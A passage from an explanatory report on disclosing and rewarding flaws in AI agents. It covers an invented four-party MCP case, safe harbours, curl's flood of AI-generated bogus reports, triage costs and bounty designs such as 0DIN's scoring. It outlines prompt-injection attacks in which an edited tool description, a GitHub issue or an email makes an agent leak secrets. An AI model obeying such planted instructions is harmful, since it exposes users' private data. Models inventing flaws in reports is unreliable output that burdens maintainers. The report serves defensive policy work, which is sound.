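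There is hardly any evidence of use so far. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and pointed out confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues give no figures for time saved or reports completed, and leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could now take a day or more. This is plausible, but the estimate comes from the people who built the alternative.

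Specialists expect the platform to need a way to filter out irrelevant reports and backing from bodies with the authority to validate them, according to El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*. A US bill would have NIST write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database.

### One flaw, four owners

Suppose the author of an MCP server builds a tool's description partly from a web page that anyone can edit. A stranger adds an instruction to the page after users have approved the server. The SDK passes the new description to the agent without marking what has changed, the agent product treats the old approval as still valid, and the model follows the instruction. Any of the four parties could have prevented the harm. (The case is invented.)

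The researcher needs to send at least four reports. The table covers a case where OpenAI made the model and a smaller company made the agent product.

| Recipient | Channel | Fields on the form | Where the recipient may send her next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI's security bounty | 7, of which 4 required | OpenAI's safety bounty; the agent's maker |
| Agent product | Email address | No form | The model developer; the server's author; the user who approved the server |
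| MCP SDK | Private report on GitHub | Not in the FLARE-AI survey | The specification's maintainers; the agent's maker |
| Server author | Private report on GitHub, if enabled | Not in the FLARE-AI survey | The agent's maker |

Eight redirections are possible here, and several would be reasonable. But they can form a loop, and no recipient has to find out whether the next recipient accepts the report.

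She could ask CERT/CC to coordinate, which means a fifth report with 13 required fields and up to 29 in total. That is probably worth the effort, because the timing of disclosure is hard to manage alone. If the server's author publishes a fix immediately, attackers learn of a weakness that the agent product still has with every other server. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether a flaw is public or soon will be, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include that question.

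FLARE-AI would help with part of this. It routes reports to developers and coordinators based on the affected AI system, so it best suits reports to the model developer and CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread through an AI supply chain, such as through a dependency on someone else's interface, and leave them to later work. An SDK and a server maintained by one person are both part of such a supply chain.

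### Who can authorise a test?

Laws against computer misuse generally depend on whether someone had permission to use a system. A safe harbour gives researchers that permission in advance, under certain conditions. IBM (2025), for example, requires them to access a computer solely for good-faith testing, avoid harming people or the company, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. HackerOne says a safe harbour doesn't cover conduct such as extortion, and advises researchers to ask first if they are unsure.

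A company's safe harbour extends only as far as its own rights. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor FAQ* describes it as an organisation's statement that research is authorised and protected from legal action "by them". A model developer therefore can't authorise tests of someone else's MCP server, and OpenAI's rule on third parties' terms reflects this limit. Only about one in five AI companies in the Edinburgh study offered a safe harbour.

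If a server's code is public, a researcher can avoid much of the risk by running a copy on her own machine with invented data. She can't do this with a commercial service that keeps its code private. She also can't always predict what an agent will do in a test. It may call a server she didn't mean to involve, or return a real person's records. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and that a statement authorising research may help a company distinguish research from such a breach.

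Governments give researchers some protection. In 2022, the US Department of Justice said it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, according to CyberScoop. The policy restrains federal prosecutors but doesn't prevent a company from suing.

Research into AI behaviour had weaker protection because it may not count as security research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrated safety flaws. A ban can end a project without a lawsuit, since the researcher needs an account to test the product. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* offered companies legal wording to protect good-faith research.

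The most relevant offer since then is HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It builds on the company's more general 2022 safe harbour, and according to CyberScoop it also extends to fields such as AI safety and to unintended behaviour with security consequences. That should help people who study agents, because they often can't tell at the start whether they are looking at a security flaw or a model behaving oddly. But it is a template, so it protects them only where an organisation has adopted it.

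### Why curl stopped paying

Legal permission doesn't help much if nobody has time to read the report. The best-documented example is curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data. It has perhaps thirty billion installations and a small team of maintainers.

curl's bug bounty began in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl, ended it on 31 January 2026. He wrote in posts collected with *The pressure* on daniel.haxx.se that more than 15 percent of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but that the rate fell below 5 percent in 2025. Many reports were what he called AI slop, in which a language model had described a flaw that didn't exist. He also complained of people who argued at length for their findings but never helped to fix anything. He hoped that ending the rewards would remove the incentive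 for "submitting made up lies".

He had already tried milder remedies. LWN reports that he added a question to the form about whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports, then stopped admitting they had. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced bad reports but didn't stop them. He considered charging a fee but decided that international payments would be a burden and that it would put off some people with genuine findings.

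Money was probably only part of the reason reports to curl rose sharply. HackerOne's figures show that over the same period, reports stayed flat or fell slightly at other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Submissions to curl did fall after the bounty ended, but the project moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

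GitHub's system gave the curl team no way to publish invalid reports or to discuss a report privately among themselves, so the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards.

### Better reports, and more of them

The reports to curl later improved, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to about 15 to 16 percent, even though nearly every report now showed signs of AI. When someone asked him online what curl had done differently, he replied, posting as bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

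This was good for curl's users but hard on its maintainers. The project was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. On those figures, the team would have confirmed at most one vulnerability about every 40 days in 2025 and could expect to confirm one a week in 2026. For each one, someone has to check the claim, write a patch, work out when the flaw first appeared and draft an advisory. By a later count, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026 (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

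The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with support contracts. Since 26 October, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Scrutinize our assessments*, it has wanted researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, so that outsiders can help to assess and fix them. The team keeps only more serious flaws private, and over 90 percent of recent submissions fell below that threshold. Stenberg accepts that attackers will also read the public reports, but says the team is doing this to avoid being overwhelmed.

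### Tighter rules elsewhere

Other organisations have made it harder to submit a report. By May 2026, HackerOne had updated its conduct rules to deal with AI tools. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), which examined the records of 590 programmes, calls this the first major response by a bounty platform. It concludes that anyone running an automated tester must now follow a written conduct policy as well as find bugs.

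HackerOne went further in the third quarter of 2026, when it received 22 percent more reports than in the previous quarter and began requiring researchers to prove their identity (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). It also uses AI agents to close clear-cut cases such as spam and duplicates, and in October it gave customers more control over how many reports their public programmes receive. Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project, makes researchers destroy one SOL token for each report they want considered for a reward, even if the report proves to be a valid duplicate.

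Apple limits how many reports a researcher can send and imposes a 30-day waiting period, though researchers can request a higher limit. The Italian startup Bynario found a flaw that could give attackers full control of a Mac but had used up its allowance, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which cites the Financial Times. Apple later contacted the company. The $200,000 in the title is the top of a black-market price estimate by Bynario's chief executive.

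A limit like Apple's also affects which flaws people report. A researcher with two findings but only one submission left will probably send the finding that is easier to prove.

### Why a flaw without a crash waits longest

Imagine a triager who needs ten minutes to run a script that crashes a program. To check an attack on an agent, he needs three hours to create the accounts, connect two servers and repeat the attack twenty times. If 15 percent of both kinds of report are valid, he confirms one crash for every 67 minutes of work and one agent flaw for every 20 hours. The agent flaw would have to be 18 times as important to deserve the same priority, and he can't judge its importance until he has done the work. (These times are invented, but the difference in effort is real.)

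A report can still succeed when the flaw is exploitable only under many conditions, provided the recipient can reproduce it. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a curl flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. An attack would require an upload of roughly the right size, a particular pattern of memory use and several other unlikely circumstances. The report included a complete, reproducible test environment, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. They rated it high severity, the project's first flaw with that rating since October 2023.

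A researcher reporting the four-party flaw can package the server and the SDK in the same way, but she can't package a model that runs on its developer's computers. The developer may update that model between her test and the triager's. She can report how often the attack works, as Stanford CRFM recommends for flaws in a model's output, but the triager still has to trust her figures or repeat the runs.

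Her report may also look like the kind that maintainers have learned to distrust. Stenberg complains that AI models combine curl's options in "crazy sequences" that no real application would use, and he intends to reject more such reports. A trust-model failure is usually a sequence of permitted steps too. Her sequence is realistic, because people do connect agents to both an issue tracker and a private file store, but a tired maintainer may stop reading before noticing that. Software that looks for duplicates could also match her report to an older prompt injection because the attack text is similar, even if the faulty approval step is new.

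### The case for narrow scope and strict proof

Recipients have good reasons to be strict. Stenberg asks for a reproducer and, if possible, a patch, because otherwise his team has to produce both. He also points out that there are almost unlimited researchers, while a project has only a few maintainers, many of them volunteers. A weak report can take time long after the team has dealt with it. One researcher wanted a CVE for a curl bug involving a type of web address that the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The team had fixed the bug in December 2025, but the dispute went to MITRE, which helps run the CVE system, and lasted until late June.

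Accepting too many reports also wastes other people's time. Every CVE in curl prompts checks and updates at organisations worldwide, even if nobody will ever encounter the flaw.

Some reported flaws have no available fix. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the term "security vulnerability" for reproducible flaws that have a specific and feasible technical fix, and treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. Transluce evaluates AI systems, so it sends reports more often than it receives them. Private warning gives a developer time to repair a flaw, which is of little use if no repair exists. Under such a definition, the leaky approval in the four-party case would qualify as a security vulnerability because the agent's maker could ask users to approve the new description, but the model's willingness to follow that description probably wouldn't.

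The same concerns apply to FLARE-AI. It accepts every kind of flaw so that reporters don't have to interpret scope rules, but this leaves more sorting to the recipients. If one submission can go to a dozen organisations, one piece of AI slop can waste the time of a dozen teams. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the routing. A coordinator that checked each report before forwarding it would reduce the waste, but it would need the staff that the recipients lack.

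These arguments justify asking for solid evidence before a team commits to a fix, a CVE or a payment, but they are less convincing as a defence of unclear rules. Maintainers can publish a list of behaviours they consider intentional, or name the party they think is responsible, in a few minutes, and doing so may prevent repeat reports.

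## How could rewards be designed to find trust-model failures?

A researcher who is paid only for accepted reports has to choose what to look for before she knows whether there is anything to find. If she cares only about money, she will compare projects by expected hourly pay, which is the probability that a programme accepts her report, multiplied by the reward and divided by the hours of work.

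Suppose an ordinary coding error takes 40 hours to find and document, has a 50 percent chance of acceptance and earns $5,000. The expected pay is 0.5 × $5,000 ÷ 40, or $62.50 an hour. A trust-model failure that involves several products might earn $15,000 but take 120 hours. Its chance of acceptance might be only 15 percent, because each recipient can say the problem belongs to somebody else. The expected pay is then 0.15 × $15,000 ÷ 120, or $18.75 an hour. She would do better to look for the coding error, even though the other reward is three times as large. (All these numbers are invented.)

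A sponsor could bring the harder project up to $62.50 an hour in several ways.

| Change to the harder project | Value needed | Sponsor's cost per accepted report |
|---|---|---|
| Better chance of acceptance | 50%, up from 15% | $15,000 |
| Less work | 36 hours, down from 120 | $15,000 |
| Larger reward | $50,000, up from $15,000 | $50,000 |
| Payment in advance | $5,250 for each attempt | $50,000 |

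The first two changes are much cheaper. A company can improve the chance of acceptance by publishing clear rules on scope, and reduce the work by supplying test accounts with the servers already connected. But clearer rules only help with reports it would otherwise reject over scope. If most reports fail because the attack doesn't work, the company still has to pay for the unsuccessful searches in some form. The table also leaves out the cost of triage, which is considerable when a company has to read almost seven reports to find one it accepts.

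*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) found that the benefits bug hunters valued most were rewards and opportunities to learn. Scope was the main thing that distinguished one programme from another, which is another reason to define it clearly.

### Does a higher price find better bugs?

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) used HackerOne's records for 2014 to 2020 to estimate that each 1 percent increase in rewards brings 0.1 to 0.2 percent more valid reports, an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. On that estimate, a company that doubled its rewards would get only about 10 to 20 percent more valid reports. The estimate doesn't account for how severe the flaws were or how much each programme had in scope, so it is weak evidence on whether higher rewards attract better reports. Ng worked at HackerOne, which has an interest in showing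 that companies with small budgets can benefit from a bounty.

Google's experience suggests that the size of the reward matters more for difficult bugs. In July 2024 it raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it.

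| Type of bug | Change in average reward | Change in bugs per month | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | +230% | +55% | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional merit | +157% | +211% | 1.34 |

For bugs in the most sensitive systems, the elasticity was 7.24, but this estimate is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4) because Google received only about three more of these bugs a month. Two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards had no significant increase in valuable bugs, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they caution that something outside the programme could still have affected the results.

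Trust-model failures take a long time to find and explain, so researchers may respond to rewards for them in much the same way. This is a guess, because the study didn't count these failures separately. The study also ended in 2024, before AI tools changed how people find and report bugs.

The number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed after Google raised its rewards. Existing researchers shifted towards more valuable bugs, and a small group of unusually productive newcomers joined. A company that pays more for trust-model failures should probably expect a few specialists rather than a large number of new researchers, which would suit a team with limited time for triage.

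Inviting those specialists privately might work better than a public offer. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but receive around ten times as many invalid reports. They also found that valid reports decline as a programme gets older, though adding new code to the scope may slow the decline. An agent's maker could similarly add new combinations of tools to the scope.

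Duplicate reports reduce the expected pay further, because often only the first reporter gets paid. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30 to 40 percent of bounty submissions. If the 50 percent chance in the first example ignored duplicates, a 35 percent duplicate rate would cut the expected pay from $62.50 to about $40.60 an hour. The effect could be worse for trust-model failures, since a company can treat many different attacks as one known problem.

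Some programmes share the reward. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which covers the Firefox browser, splits it between outside researchers who report the same bug within 48 hours. This makes a long project less risky for researchers without increasing the total reward.

### Is it a mistake to pay for each bypass?

Anthropic paid Elad Meged for each of his three rounds of attacks on its coding agent. He told Help Net Security that a bounty puts a price on one bug, so a company can pay generously several times and still treat each bug as isolated. Paying for each bypass creates "a perverse signal" that the company considers the matter closed, even though the underlying weakness remains. Each repair also helped Meged choose his next target by showing him where Anthropic had moved the boundary of what it considered safe.

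Meged nevertheless thinks Anthropic was right to pay. A payment gives a researcher a reason to report the vulnerability and keep looking, and a quick repair protects users from a known attack while the company considers a larger redesign, which could take months. Three reports about the same agent are also better evidence of a common cause than one. If Anthropic had withheld payment until it had a structural fix, it might have learned less and left users exposed longer.

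So the payments seem less of a problem than what a company does after making them. It could fix each hole immediately but keep a separate record of the failed assumption open until it has changed the design. It could also pay more for a second bypass of the same assumption, since that shows the first fix was too narrow. Anthropic's written rules, by contrast, allow a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

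Rising payments would give a researcher with two bypasses a reason to hold one back, but competition limits how long she can wait. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes how, when rewards rise over time and only the first reporter is paid, a researcher wants to report before anyone else but not so early that she misses a larger reward.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that earns a $10,000 reward now or $10,500 next month, and there is an 8 percent chance that someone else reports it first if she waits. Waiting is worth 0.92 × $10,500, or $9,660, so she should report now. If the chance were only 2 percent, waiting would be worth $10,290, and she would have a reason to delay. Few people look for trust-model failures, so the chance of another report is low, and a company that uses rising payments should keep the increases small.

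### How 0DIN values an attack on an agent

Mozilla's 0DIN began accepting reports about other companies' agents in March 2026. According to Eddings (2026), in *0DIN Expands*, it judges them on four things:

- **The type of violation.** The attacker may read private data, change it, or run code.
- **The impact.** Leaking an unimportant private file counts as low, leaking source code as medium, and leaking credentials or a whole database as high.
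- **The route to the victim.** An attack rates highest if the agent triggers it while processing a document or message, without any action by the victim. It rates lower if the victim has to open something in the normal course of work, and lowest if the attacker has to persuade her to do something. 0DIN doesn't pay if she has to paste the attacker's instructions into the agent.
- **The number of products affected.** This may be a single product, a whole class such as coding agents that use MCP, or agents of several kinds from several vendors.

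The last criterion is especially useful for finding trust-model failures. When a flaw affects many products, each vendor can treat it as someone else's responsibility, but 0DIN pays more because the flaw is widespread. Eddings's example of a top report describes an instruction in a GitHub issue that makes any MCP-connected coding agent send a repository's secrets to an attacker, which is nearly the same attack as the issue-tracker leak.

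The prices fit that example less well. For two of the three types of violation, 0DIN's *Program Scope* gave higher figures in April 2026 than 0DIN's terms of 2 October 2026 suggest.

| Violation | Price range in April 2026 | Usual maximum under the October terms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private data | $1,000–$5,000 | $2,500 |
| Changing data | $2,500–$7,500 | $5,000 |
| Running code or commands | $5,000–$15,000 | $15,000 |

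The October terms rate unauthorised reading as low to medium severity, and 0DIN generally pays no more than $2,500 for a medium flaw. It sets each reward at its discretion, so it could pay more for flaws that let attackers steal secrets. But a researcher who spent 120 hours on the issue-tracker leak, with a 50 percent chance of earning $2,500, could expect only about $10 an hour.

0DIN reduces the risk of wasted work by letting researchers send a short summary first. It promises to say within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much 0DIN might pay. Suppose the researcher in the $18.75 example needs 20 hours to get a rough result and has a 40 percent chance of hearing that the flaw is in scope. If she spends the other 100 hours only after a yes, her average project takes 60 hours instead of 120. Her expected pay doubles to $37.50 an hour without the sponsor raising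 the reward.

0DIN also splits the reward for flaws of medium or higher severity between people who report the same flaw within seven days. After reaching an agreement with the researcher, it tries to contact the vendor, which gets up to 120 days to fix an application flaw before 0DIN publishes it. The terms refer to a single "affected vendor", so they don't specify who would coordinate a fix that needs changes from several companies.

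The rules also leave out some trust-model failures. A reported attack on an application must begin with a prompt injection, which excludes the attack on a proxy that reuses an old consent cookie, because that attack doesn't involve a model. In April the scope page listed eight applications, including Cursor, Windsurf and Microsoft's Copilot, although Eddings had announced 29 products in March.

There is little public evidence of how well the agent rules work. 0DIN's published index lists 31 disclosures, 29 of them jailbreaks. Only one clearly describes an agent-style data leak, in which an instruction hidden in an email made Mistral's Le Chat reveal data. The index doesn't give the amounts paid. It may also understate recent work on agents, because 0DIN waits for vendors before publishing.

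### Paying for a broken promise

A company could also publish a security property, something its agent should never do, and pay anyone who makes the agent do it. For example, it could promise that text from a public issue cannot make the agent send a private file outside the company. A researcher would only have to show this happening, without arguing about whether the attack was a prompt injection, a tool flaw or a bad combination of permissions.

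Mozilla has used this idea in Firefox by tying rewards to barriers it has already described. *Bug Bounty Program Updates* (2020) introduced a bounty for getting past defences on a published list. *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) limits the category for the highest-impact attacks and sandbox escapes to those that compromise the browser's parent process, which has more privileges than the processes it supervises. These are good precedents, but the announcements don't show whether the rewards produced better reports, and a browser's barriers are much easier to define than an agent's.

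A published property could also cover attacks that work only occasionally. Suppose a company promises that no text will cause a leak in more than one run in 1,000. A researcher tries the same text in 100 fresh runs and gets three leaks. If the promise were true and the runs were independent, the chance of three or more leaks would be less than 0.02 percent. The company could therefore accept the report, even though a 3 percent success rate is far below OpenAI's 50 percent threshold.

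The weakness of this design is that the company writes the promise, so the company may promise only what it is sure of, or exclude any setup with other companies' servers, where many trust-model failures occur. A promise about a standard setup with two or three common servers would be more useful than a broad one full of exceptions.

### Paying more for a repair that closes a class

A company could also pay a bonus when a report leads to a fix that blocks a whole class of attacks. This would address part of Meged's complaint, because the researcher would gain from explaining the general problem instead of reporting its variants one by one.

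Google already pays for security improvements to open-source software through its Patch Rewards Program. It suggested that programme as an alternative when it stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products on 1 October 2026, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that most were invalid. Piao and colleagues found three AI vendors that ask researchers to propose a remedy with their report, but this is different from paying a bonus for a fix that works.

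Patches can be as unreliable as bug reports. TechRadar describes a test by the security company 1Password in which 49.3 percent of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. A bonus for submitting a patch would therefore attract many bad ones. The company running the bounty would do better to pay the ordinary reward when it confirms the flaw, and the bonus only after someone else has tested the patch against new variants of the attack.

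An outsider can't write the patch for a harness whose code is private, so the bonus would have to reward her diagnosis as well. If she loses the bonus whenever somebody finds another bypass, she has a reason not to report one she finds herself. The company could avoid this by paying her the full reward for any later bypass she reports.

This design has a real precedent in payments for patches, but the bonus for closing a class of agent flaws is still a proposal.

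### Paying before anyone finds a flaw

A grant or a paid design review funds the work of searching for failures. For example, a company might hire a reviewer to trace every point where an agent's output reaches a step with more access, then publish her findings even if she discovers no working attack.

In the table at the start of this section, a $5,250 advance plus a $15,000 reward costs the sponsor as much per accepted report as a $50,000 reward alone. The advance is guaranteed, whereas with the reward alone the researcher has an 85 percent chance of earning nothing for three weeks' work. People who can't afford to gamble three weeks' income would probably look for trust-model failures only if they were offered the advance.

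The best argument for this approach comes from a model of the market for undisclosed flaws, which HackerOne worked on with researchers from MIT and Harvard. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* reports that encouraging tools and techniques for discovering flaws reduces attackers' supply of them more efficiently than bounties alone. For agents, that could mean funding a tool that follows private data between MCP servers. But the model covers conventional software flaws, so it gives only indirect support to grants for agent research.

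A sponsor that pays in advance has to judge researchers instead of results, so it may keep choosing well-known ones, some of whom may do superficial work. Paying in stages would reduce this risk. A company that commissions a review of its own product can also limit what the reviewer examines or publishes. Agreeing on publication before work starts would reduce that risk.

### Competitions on a target built for the purpose

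A competition avoids several of the obstacles that make an ordinary report of a data leak difficult, because the organiser can build the whole system that researchers attack. The organiser could connect an agent to an issue tracker and a file store, fill both with invented data, and offer a prize for extracting a marked file. Entrants wouldn't need permission from several companies, and the organiser could fix the model's version and run every entry the same number of times.

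Microsoft's Copilot bounty for participants in a hacking event was a partial example, but it excluded insecurely designed agents that users had built. A competition meant to find trust-model failures would have to include such agents, since the flaw is often an unsafe combination of tools.

The prize also has to grow with the number of entrants. If 50 teams each spend 60 hours competing for $100,000, the average pay is about $33 an hour. With 200 teams, it falls to about $8, and experienced researchers may stay away. Paying every team that finds a different cause would help more than a single large prize.

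Scoring is harder, because entrants who earn points for each successful attack will submit many wordings of the same injection. The organiser would have to group entries by the assumption they break, which takes expert judgement. The organiser should also keep some combinations of tools secret until the event, or entrants may find only the flaws it had in mind. A flaw in an invented company's system matters only if somebody checks whether real products have it too.

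### A shared fund for shared protocols

A pooled fund suits flaws that affect many companies but have no obvious payer. The best-known example is the Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs with money from software companies to reward flaws in open-source software. According to IBM's *5 Things New with Bug Bounty Programs*, the program helped coordinate the discovery of more than 1,000 flaws between 2013 and 2021. It has paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*.

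The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest an average of roughly $1,500 per flaw. Even if a report were certain to be accepted, 120 hours of work would earn only $12.50 an hour. The fund is good evidence that companies can jointly pay for ordinary bugs in shared software, but it would have to offer much larger rewards for projects that take weeks.

Its eligibility rule would also exclude some of the most important failures. Before the fund's pause, HackerOne paid 80 percent of each reward to the researcher and 20 percent to the project, but only after the project's maintainers had accepted the flaw, fixed it and published an advisory or CVE. This condition protected maintainers from people who wanted payment for unconfirmed claims. Under the same rule, OX Security would have received nothing for its report about the MCP SDKs, because the maintainers considered the behaviour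 intentional.

HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the fund on 27 March 2026, saying that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them. The fund was still paused in May, when Blizine (2026) quoted a HackerOne spokesperson as saying that reward levels adjust automatically to what sponsors contribute. A researcher starting a three-month project would therefore have had trouble predicting her reward even before the pause.

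Projects that depended on the fund had little other money for rewards. Node.js, widely used software for running JavaScript outside a browser, had taken part since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no budget of its own for rewards, though it still accepts reports.

AI companies are willing to pool money for open-source security. Clubic reports that Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have given the Linux Foundation $12.5 million for AI tools that help maintainers sort reports. None of it goes to the people who find the flaws. A tenth of that sum would pay for about 83 findings at $15,000 each.

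A similar fund for MCP is only a proposal, but the Internet Bug Bounty's difficulties suggest how to design one. Sponsors would need to commit money for several years so that researchers could rely on the published rewards, and some of that money would have to pay for triage and repairs from the beginning. A panel independent of the maintainers should be able to reward a well-demonstrated design flaw before anyone agrees on a fix. The maintainers could still decide that the behaviour is intentional, but they would have to respond to a documented case, and the researcher would be paid for making it.
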